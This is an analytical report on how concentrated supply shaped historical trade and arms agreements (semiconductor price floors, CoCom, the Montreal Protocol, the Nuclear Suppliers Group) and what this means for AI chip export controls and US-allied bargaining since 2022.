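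For several months many companies carried on as before. Irwin repeats stories of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the US border by car. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 per chip made one trip worth more than $40,000. The Japanese subsidiary of the American company Texas Instruments was reportedly among the least cooperative producers. To get proof of sales below the price floor, the Central Intelligence Agency lured agents of the Japanese company Oki into making such sales of DRAMs in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. The White House claimed that at the end of February 1987 DRAMs were selling in third countries at 59% of fair value on average.

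Simple cartel theory would not have predicted this. In that theory, six equal suppliers can sustain an agreement with a discount factor of 0.83 if they notice breaches within a period, and the producers all stood to gain from higher prices. Yet Japan told the GATT panel that the scheme would collapse if manufacturers pursued their own profits and ignored MITI. It added that monitoring helped remove each company's suspicion that the others were cheating. The six producers evidently still needed someone to collect their data and press them to comply, which is how trade associations kept some larger cartels together.

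On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. The administration attributed $135 million of this to cheap sales in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on foreign companies' share of the Japanese market. That share had risen from 8.6% to 9.0% in the first quarter, but nobody knew this until well after officials had begun preparing the tariffs.

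The tariffs covered computers, televisions and power tools, but not chips, and were aimed at the exports of the main Japanese chipmakers. Except for laptops, Americans could buy close substitutes for these goods elsewhere. A buyer can therefore punish a supplier it depends on if it also buys many other goods from the same country. The United States was unusually well placed to do this, but most countries that import AI chips today are not.

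The tariffs worked, at least on prices. According to Irwin, Japanese companies began to follow MITI's directives more closely, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased that the threat backed them up. The United States lifted the tariffs connected with third-country sales in June and November 1987. It kept the other $165 million until 1991, although the Los Angeles Times' *Japan warned the United States to remove* (1987) reports that Japan threatened to take the matter to GATT. The foreign share of the Japanese market reached 20.2% at the end of 1992, a year late and with help from a weak Japanese economy.

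### Profits, prices and new producers

The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, in an industry where prices normally fall fast. A boom in computer sales and MITI's production cuts both contributed. According to market analysts cited by Irwin, Japanese producers earned about $1.2 billion in 1988 on the next generation of DRAMs alone. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the price floor harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. The floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, about 90% of which were Japanese by Baldwin's figures. It did not apply inside Japan, so it raised costs only for chip users elsewhere.

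By one rough estimate, foreign producers gained $835 million, American producers gained $260 million and buyers lost $1.2 billion. Buyers lost more than suppliers gained, as in the earlier export-tax example. Prices stayed well above the official floors even after MITI began to intervene less in 1989. Several economists suspected that Japanese producers had learned from the controls how to coordinate without further help.

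Comparing the two kinds of memory gives the best evidence that concentration mattered. Both had price floors, but EPROM prices did not soar as DRAM prices did. American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese producers had a much smaller share of that market and less power over the price. However, the computer boom may have raised demand for DRAMs more than for EPROMs, which could explain part of the difference. The figures for Europe also conflict. Contract prices that the United States gave the GATT panel rose by 32% for the DRAM and 47% for the EPROM in the two months after the tariffs, but Japan's figures for export prices to Europe show no such jump. The panel decided that the price data gave no clear picture, though it saw some evidence of an increase.

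High prices attracted new producers. American companies tried to return to the market through a joint venture, U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest in it or commit to buying from it. South Korean companies did better. Irwin writes that higher DRAM prices accelerated the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Goldstar and Hyundai later combined their memory businesses into what became SK hynix, which now leads in high-bandwidth memory along with Samsung. The market is still concentrated, but now in South Korea. An agreement based on today's suppliers could become outdated in the same way, especially if it raises prices and so attracts new producers.

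Pressure from buyers eventually ended the price floors. American computer makers had objected from the start but did not organise until 1989, when IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed their own lobby. The US government told chipmakers and computer makers to settle their differences, and the 1991 replacement agreement kept the 20% target but dropped the floors.

### The GATT panel on export monitoring

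Other countries were not party to the agreement, but it affected the prices they paid. Singapore told the GATT panel that DRAM prices there had risen by half and that delivery times had grown from 4–6 weeks to as much as three months. It said small assemblers without long-term contracts had suffered most. Hong Kong and Brazil reported similar problems. The European Community brought the formal complaint and named only Japan, because Japan was the country controlling its exports.

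Japan replied that it had restricted nothing, because MITI had only made requests that companies were free to ignore and had never denied a licence because of a price. The panel decided that informal guidance counts as a government restriction when companies have sufficient incentives or disincentives to follow it and its effect depends essentially on government action. Japan's measures met both conditions. Companies knew that their government had given the United States a commitment and could identify anyone who undercut the floor, and they had behaved differently before January 1987, when the pressure was weaker. The panel found that the monitoring scheme and the licence delays both broke the GATT rule against export restrictions. It found no proof that Japan's efforts to increase imports favoured American companies.

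After the ruling, an unnamed MITI official said it was "almost impossible" to satisfy both the Americans and the Europeans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*. Japan had already separated price monitoring from export licensing in November 1987. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that in March 1989 Japan announced it would collect export prices only after the goods had left. Later that year the European Community, which had won its case against a price floor, made its own agreement with Japan, setting minimum prices for chips sold in Europe.

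By this reasoning, a government that quietly urged its chipmakers to refuse a buyer could also be restricting exports, even without a written rule. But the Community did not ask the panel to judge CoCom's controls, which used the same licensing system for security purposes.

### CoCom and the propeller machines

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually had seventeen members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of goods to be kept from communist countries. CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone, so each government enforced the lists under its own law.

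Every decision required the agreement of all members. A government that wanted to sell a listed item had to request an exception, and any other member could block it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States blocked exceptions for the Soviet Union for most of a decade. Any member could also block a proposal to add an item or remove one, so the lists were usually a compromise between the United States, which wanted more restrictions, and European governments, which wanted to trade.

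A veto could control what governments approved, but not what a company exported by lying to its own government. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, delivered four large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines could shape ships' propellers very precisely, and a more precise propeller makes a submarine quieter. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. Both companies had described the equipment in their export papers as a simpler, permitted type.

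The sale took years to detect. In December 1985 a former employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They opened a criminal investigation only in 1987, after the United States had pressed them with its own intelligence. By then it was too late under Japanese law to prosecute anyone for the original deliveries, so the charges concerned later shipments of parts and software. The machines were large, but a false description got them past customs. Governments might also be slow to notice a forbidden delivery of chipmaking equipment.

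Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and strengthened its export law, and the parent company's two most senior executives resigned. The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba's products, but American companies that bought Toshiba's components lobbied against the ban. A 1988 law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, but its only penalty for the Toshiba parent company was exclusion from government contracts, with exceptions. Supplier concentration weakened the punishment, because Toshiba was one of the leading makers of DRAMs, which were then in short supply.

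The extent of the damage from the sale is disputed. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and Soviet agents had also obtained American naval secrets through a spy ring. A Norwegian police inquiry reported that companies in other CoCom countries, including France, had also sold restricted machine tools to the Soviet Union.

CoCom could deny advanced machinery to the Soviet bloc because its members together made most of the world's supply. Members complied in large part because they depended on the United States, and a 1951 US law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc. US pressure did not always work. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the United States gave way within months. CoCom closed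 in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere they break down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s, a few chemical companies, mostly in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, made most CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter.

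The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had at least ten more years. The treaty could take effect only after eleven countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no large consumer had to fear acting alone.

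Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Those countries could not export CFCs to members and, after a few years, could not import CFCs from them either. Barrett's basic model has no such penalty for staying out. The ban also discouraged companies from moving production to non-member countries.

Trade restrictions alone did not persuade China and India to join the protocol. Both had large populations, few refrigerators and growing chemical industries. In 1990 the richer members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and the promise of another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent several billion dollars, and every member state of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

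Illegal trade began when the phase-out made CFCs scarce in rich countries while factories elsewhere could still produce them legally. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States, often labelled as recycled material, which was exempt. Russia, an important source, told the other members in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline. They responded mainly with money, eventually paying to close its CFC factories in 2000. A 1997 amendment required every country to license its imports and exports, which allowed officials to compare the exporting and importing countries' records of a shipment.

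Atmospheric scientists discovered a later breach by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using the chemical illegally. Chinese authorities acted, and emissions fell again. Computation leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so an agreement limiting the use of chips could not rely on outsiders to detect a breach from thousands of kilometres away.

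Having only a few producers made the early negotiations simpler, but the producers' interests had also changed. DuPont and its main competitors expected to develop substitutes that would sell for more than CFCs, which had become a cheap commodity. A worldwide phase-out would create the market for these substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated that the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancers, were many times the cost, so the United States had reason to act even if few other countries did. A plain limit on computing would reduce an AI chip supplier's sales, so the supplier would have a comparable interest only if an agreement required buyers to replace their existing chips with ones that were easier to inspect.

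### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London the following year: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The group had grown to fifteen by 1978, when it published guidelines that required buyers of nuclear equipment to accept international inspections and promise not to use the goods for explosives. The guidelines are not a treaty, and members apply them through their own export laws.

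Suppliers that compete for customers are tempted to relax their terms. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union together stopped states from exploiting this competition to get nuclear weapons. The two rivals agreed on little else, but both preferred a world with few nuclear powers and could put pressure on their own allies. Her explanation therefore differs from one based on the number of suppliers. She warns that the conditions for restraining competition may be weakening.

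The first guidelines covered goods made specially for nuclear use. *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks*, a paper from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explains that governments paid little attention to dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, until 1991. That year they discovered that Iraq had built a fairly sophisticated weapons programme by importing such goods. The group added a list of dual-use items in 1992.

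Controlling more items meant including more suppliers, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to grow. *Nuclear Suppliers Group & Regimes*, a web page archived in January 2009, puts the membership at 45, and it has been 48 since 2013. Members decide by consensus, so one government can keep a supplier out. Hiroshima for Peace reports that China has led the opposition to India's application, arguing that applicants must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India has a substantial nuclear industry, so the consensus rule leaves a potential supplier outside the group.

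Buyers could avoid the established suppliers altogether by using the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the 1970s Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to the enrichment industry. He used them for Pakistan's programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A company in Malaysia made thousands of components for Libya and said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Traders in Dubai handled shipments. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group, but businessmen and engineers from several member countries also took part.

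Intelligence agencies had followed the network for years before American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying the Malaysian parts to Libya in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The UN Security Council then required every country, not only the members of a suppliers' club, to have export controls on such goods.

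### Six to fifty-nine manufacturers, or one to three

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a non-proliferation agreement for chips and uses the group as a benchmark. It reports that each dual-use good on the group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. If each company independently had a 10% chance of selling to a forbidden buyer, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 73% with 3 companies, 53% with 6, and 0.2% with 59.

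The nuclear figures are hard to check. Belfield credits them to "Doyle 2019", but his reference list has no such entry. He does not say whether the count includes every company able to make a good or only current sellers, or whether subsidiaries of one company count separately. The chip figure also varies within the paper, since he later describes many steps as having a single company. A count of makers leaves out their market shares, which the Herfindahl-Hirschman index includes.

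One count also measures goods, while the other measures production steps. A weapons programme needs many controlled goods at once, so the most useful one to deny it is the scarcest, which has about six makers on these figures. The difference between six and one to three is much smaller than the difference between 59 and one to three. The comparison still favours chip controls, and ASML's machines are far harder to copy than a centrifuge part, which a competent workshop could make from stolen drawings. But the comparison covers only the sale of goods. After the goods have arrived, inspectors can look for enriched uranium, whereas in a data centre they would have to find out what the chips had computed.

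### Comparing the four agreements

| | Suppliers at the start | Promise | How breaches came to light | Response | Part played by concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Japan, 1986 | Six main Japanese companies | Price floors; a larger foreign share in Japan | Price reports, a CIA purchase, market data | US tariffs on other goods; floors dropped in 1991 | Raised DRAM prices; did not prevent early cheating |
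| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Many companies in a few allied countries | Deny listed goods to communist states | A former employee; US intelligence | National penalties; a softened US ban | Made denial possible; also weakened punishment |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A small number of chemical companies | Phase out CFCs | Customs checks; atmospheric measurements | Licensing, aid, national enforcement | Simplified the first bargain |
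| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Seven governments | Inspections as a condition of supply | India's test; inspections in Iraq; intelligence | Longer lists, more members, a UN duty | Helped with reactors, much less with dual-use parts |

Having few suppliers did not ensure compliance without outside pressure in any of these cases, though four cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion. They are well known partly because governments reached agreement, so they leave out attempts that failed. One attempt failed in 1946, when supply was about as concentrated as it could be. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed placing atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union would not accept the plan. The cases also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of concentration. Only the contrast between DRAMs and EPROMs comes close to holding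 other factors constant, and it concerns prices rather than security.

Other explanations fit parts of the record at least as well. Cheap substitutes account for much of the Montreal Protocol's success, since they let producers stay profitable and consumers continue using refrigerators. Governments tightened the protocol's limits as substitutes improved, even while CFC production was growing in developing countries. Side payments also helped, openly through the protocol's Multilateral Fund and less openly through the price floors in the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement, which gave Japanese companies a windfall for complying.

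Alliance pressure is the hardest influence to separate from the concentration of supply. Japan depended on the United States for both its defence and its largest export market when it accepted the price floors, and CoCom's European members depended on American protection. The end of CoCom is some evidence that the alliance mattered more than concentration. Between 1989 and 1994 no new suppliers took the lead in advanced technology from its members, but their common enemy disappeared and the agreement ended as a result. Today's chokepoints lie mostly in countries that rely on the United States for security, so both influences are again present in the controls that these governments have adopted since 2022. A falling-out among the allies could therefore weaken those controls even if no new chipmaker entered the market.

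## How supplier governments have cooperated and bargained since 2022

The United States acted alone when it restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Chinese factories could still order many comparable machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and American toolmakers lost the business. To close that gap, the US government needed only the Dutch and Japanese governments to join it, which is close to the minimum for any agreement to deny exports. Within four months, both agreed to part of what it wanted. The US government has been seeking the rest since then, while repeatedly changing its own policy on which chips China may buy.

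### How US law reaches goods made abroad

Export laws normally apply to goods that leave the country, but the foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods that may never have been in the United States, because they were made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines each version of the rule by the American technology or software used, the resulting product, and the destination or user. A foreign shipment falls under US law only if it matches all three criteria.

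The rule also covers the products of a factory whose essential equipment came from American technology, so it applies to TSMC. TSMC makes its most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, but it uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and in October 2022 it added versions for advanced AI chips and supercomputers. The rule applies regardless of the American share of a chip's value. Nobody runs an advanced factory without American machines, so concentration in toolmaking gives the United States power over chip manufacturing, where its own companies have a small share.

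In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same method to chipmaking machines. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, one new rule covers foreign-made chipmaking equipment and another covers goods for certain listed companies. An etching machine assembled in Japan, for example, can need a US licence if a foundry used American equipment to make its controller chips. Almost any modern machine could meet that test, but the bureau exempted shipments from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which it expected to apply suitable controls of their own.

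The United States can bargain with its allies by offering that exemption or threatening to withdraw it. How well the penalties deter a company depends on what it has to lose. In 2023 Seagate, a hard drive maker with large American operations, agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei in breach of the rule. A foreign company with no American customers, suppliers or banks would have less to fear.

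### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government withheld the necessary licence from 2019 onward, after American lobbying. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands extended the restrictions to less advanced equipment. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did so for the better immersion lithography machines and some deposition tools in September. Immersion machines use deep-ultraviolet light and put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The Dutch government added two older immersion models in 2024 and some measuring equipment in 2025.

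The Dutch and Japanese rules came nine to eleven months after the American ones. The allied rules list machines and do not name China, while the American rules also restrict particular companies, factories and uses. An unlisted machine going to an advanced Chinese factory may therefore need an American licence but not a Dutch or Japanese one.

Servicing is the largest remaining difference. The United States bars its toolmakers from maintaining equipment in China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even for machines those companies could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work at the factories full-time, calibrating machines and replacing worn parts. ChinaTalk says servicing in China can bring a company up to a quarter of its income, so the difference also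 puts American firms at a disadvantage.

### What toolmakers sold to China

ASML's sales to China rose sharply after the controls began.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | about €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 26% | about €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 36% | about €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 29% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 | about 20% (company forecast) | – |

The 2025 figures and the forecast come from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which cites ASML's annual report and Reuters. The figures for earlier years come from ASML's own reports. Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy before the rules tightened, but some of the increase occurred because other customers postponed deliveries in 2023 and ASML used the free capacity to fill older Chinese orders.

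Other toolmakers followed the same pattern as ASML. A US House committee reported in 2025 that the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers legally sold $38 billion worth of equipment to China in 2024, two thirds more than in 2022. American companies therefore shared in the boom, and the controls had left much equipment unrestricted in all three countries.

The European Commission and the bill's American supporters describe these sales differently. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said there was "no leakage" from European controls, while FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026) describes an "allied gap" that Congress should close. Both can be right, since Europe may enforce its rules well and those rules may still permit sales that the US government wants to stop. The disagreement is about what the parties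 promised, which outsiders cannot determine because the parties never published their January 2023 understanding.

### An ultimatum to the allies

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would set a deadline for allied supplier countries to adopt controls equivalent to US controls. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply US law to their machines, chiefly by extending the foreign direct product rule.

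Zhang reports in The Epoch Times that the Senate version allows 150 days, with a conditional extension of up to 90. The version that a House committee approved in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows 240 days and a single waiver of up to 60. The longest possible wait is therefore 240 days under the Senate version and 300 under the House version. Waiting could give China time to stockpile machines, so the House text requires officials who want the waiver to explain what they are doing to prevent this.

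Both versions of the MATCH Act cover servicing as well as sales. The Senate's covers every facility run by Huawei or the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. It also covers immersion lithography machines anywhere in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that SMIC uses these machines to make its 7-nanometre chips and that China has no proven domestic replacement for volume production.

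The effect of a servicing ban is uncertain. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because the toolmakers' field engineers in China are mostly Chinese and would probably stay to work for the factories. Parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. A lithography machine needs new lasers from time to time, usually from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might supply them instead, though perhaps not at the same quality.

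The MATCH Act's sponsors have attached it to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the act. Negotiators had softened the servicing provisions to require companies to get US permission to maintain restricted machines, instead of banning the work outright. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text.

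### Whether a sole supplier's government can be compelled

The Dutch government has tried to stop the bill rather than negotiate its terms, as Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November. The next day, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do", according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate" and "unacceptable" and wanted Congress to separate it from the defence budget, Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* reports. He planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

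Other European governments supported him. Šefčovič said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". On 2 December Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" at a meeting in Paris, where President Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all EU instruments remained available but France would not react impulsively. One of these, in force since 2023, lets the EU respond to economic coercion by restricting trade, investment and public contracts.

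The dispute is more about method than purpose. The Netherlands says it shares American security concerns, but it prefers to judge each licence application separately, while the bill would presume denial. Jetten also argues that cutting ASML off from China would encourage Chinese innovation. ASML has a commercial interest in that argument, but the argument is consistent with what happened after 1986, when high memory prices helped South Korean producers.

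The United States could probably compel ASML to comply even if it could not persuade the Dutch government. Losing American light sources and lasers could halt most of ASML's production, while obeying the bill would cost it at most its Chinese business, about 20% of this year's sales. On a crude comparison of revenue alone, ASML should obey if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the United States would cut it off completely.

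A complete cut-off would harm American industry more than continued Dutch servicing in China does, because TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron all need ASML's machines, and Nvidia and every American AI developer depend on them indirectly. The bill therefore relies mainly on smaller penalties, such as fines and restrictions on how ASML may use American components. It also takes the decision away from officials who might prefer to let the deadline pass, which makes the threat more credible than one a president could trade away.

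European governments could respond by forbidding ASML to comply, much as they defied the United States over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. But when the EU forbade its companies to obey the sanctions that the United States restored on Iran in 2018, most large companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more.

China can also threaten ASML. According to Zhang, Chinese regulations issued in April 2026 allow the authorities to fine foreign companies, freeze their assets or restrict their trade if they help carry out foreign laws that China considers overreaching. ASML could then break Chinese law by obeying American law. The company has pricing power as the only maker of EUV machines, but that does not free it from these conflicting demands.

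### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also invited other governments to cooperate. Its initiative on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a declaration. The signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel, according to VOA (2026). The State Department said the initiative aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that might use their position as leverage. The signatories agreed to cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure.

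The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, while it was lobbying against the MATCH Act. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes the founding declaration as non-binding and says that joining did not settle the export control dispute. That may explain why joining was easy, since a government can promise to cooperate without deciding whether its engineers may repair machines in China.

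Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Britain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today, defines sensitive technologies broadly as goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage if they acquired them. The signatories call protecting these technologies a "shared endeavor" and plan working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation.

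The declaration has no enforcement clause. It does not specify items to withhold or supply, provide for inspections or reports, or set consequences for a breach, so a signatory could sell almost anything and still claim to have complied. The declaration could help later agreements by giving the parties common definitions, which the 1986 semiconductor agreement badly lacked, although according to a footnote, some participants take "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence".

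The signatories also do not cover the whole supply chain. The Netherlands, which hosts the only EUV supplier, and Taiwan, which hosts the dominant foundry, did not sign.

### Export controls in trade deals and at the WTO

Trade deals can create firmer obligations because the stronger party can withhold tariff relief. The October 2025 agreement between the United States and Malaysia calls on Malaysia to align with American export controls and to keep its companies from filling orders that those controls forbid. Malaysia packages and tests many chips, and US officials have worried about diversion through its data centres. The United States can terminate the agreement and restore an earlier tariff if a Malaysian trade deal with another country threatens essential American interests.

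This is much closer to enforcement than anything in the Pax Silica texts, but it is one-sided, because Malaysia takes on duties tied to American controls that the US government can change by itself. The tariff threat was also weaker than it looked. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law the president had used for those tariffs does not authorise tariffs, so any future threat needs a different legal basis.

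The European Union accepted a looser exchange in a joint statement with the United States in August 2025. The EU said it intended to spend at least $40 billion on American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States. Once these were in place, the United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports. The EU would thus get assured access to chips in return for helping to deny them to others, but the statement is not a treaty, and "endeavor" leaves the United States plenty of room to refuse.

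In December 2022 China requested consultations at the WTO over the American chip controls, the first step in a formal dispute. Three years later it had still not asked for a panel to judge the case. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself what its security requires and that a panel has no authority to review that decision.

A WTO ruling in China's favour would have limited practical value. In the same month that China complained about the chip controls, WTO panels rejected the American argument that national security justified its steel tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no quorum since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. The appeal therefore cannot be heard, and the dispute remains unresolved. The United States could block a final ruling on the chip controls in the same way, so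 China's complaint shows little about whether they are lawful.

### China's chokepoint in rare earths

China has had more success with a chokepoint of its own, rare earths. These metals are used in the strong magnets of electric motors, weapons and precision machinery. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refined 91% of the world's main magnet rare earths in 2024. That share alone puts the HHI by country at 0.83 or more, higher than for chip fabrication, memory or cloud services.

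In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced higher tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Car factories in several countries ran short within weeks. The United States meanwhile stopped sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted that restriction in July after China agreed to issue export licences faster.

A larger exchange of restrictions followed that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value. This copied the American method of regulating a foreign product through one of its ingredients. China planned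 to review licence applications case by case when they involved the most advanced chips or the equipment to make them.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period, halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and paused new port fees for Chinese ships. China kept its April 2025 licensing system, so it could still apply pressure. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

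The trade was close to the kind of bargain that the repeated games predict. Each side could hurt the other quickly, see whether the other had complied, and resume its own measures at short notice. The bargain had no court, inspectors or treaty. It is also fragile. China's suspension of a separate ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November 2026, NDTV reported shortly before. After the United States tightened its chip rules that month, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

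China's advantage should shrink as other countries build refineries. These take years and money to build, but they don't require any technology as hard to copy as EUV lithography. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. Clayton and colleagues' formula implies that rivals' first sales would weaken China's position more than later ones.

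Smaller countries have less to bargain with. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands is home to ASML, but the government did not threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines in response.

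### American reversals on the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its chip export limits in 2023. It calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory, which helps it run trained AI models. The much stronger H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has better memory. The United States changed its policy on the H20 and H200 three times in 2025, and China changed its policy too.

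| Date | United States | China or Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, stopping sales | Nvidia takes a charge of $4.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese officials discourage purchases |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Allows the H200 case by case, with a 25% tariff | Chinese officials restrict imports |
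| November 2026 | Leaves the H200 policy in place but tightens other rules | Nvidia stops shipping |

The July reversal was connected with the rare-earth talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets. After telling allies for three years that the controls protected military security, the United States was exchanging one of them for a commercial concession. The magnets also go into American weapons, and governments sometimes have to trade one security interest for another. But the allies that had restricted their own companies had no say in the exchange.

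The terms for the H200 were more elaborate. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers or reduce the supply available to them, Chinese buyers had to pass security checks, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the United States could charge a 25% tariff when they arrived for testing. This tariff has much the same effect as an export tax, which the Constitution prohibits. The government therefore earns revenue from approving sales that it could block as too dangerous.

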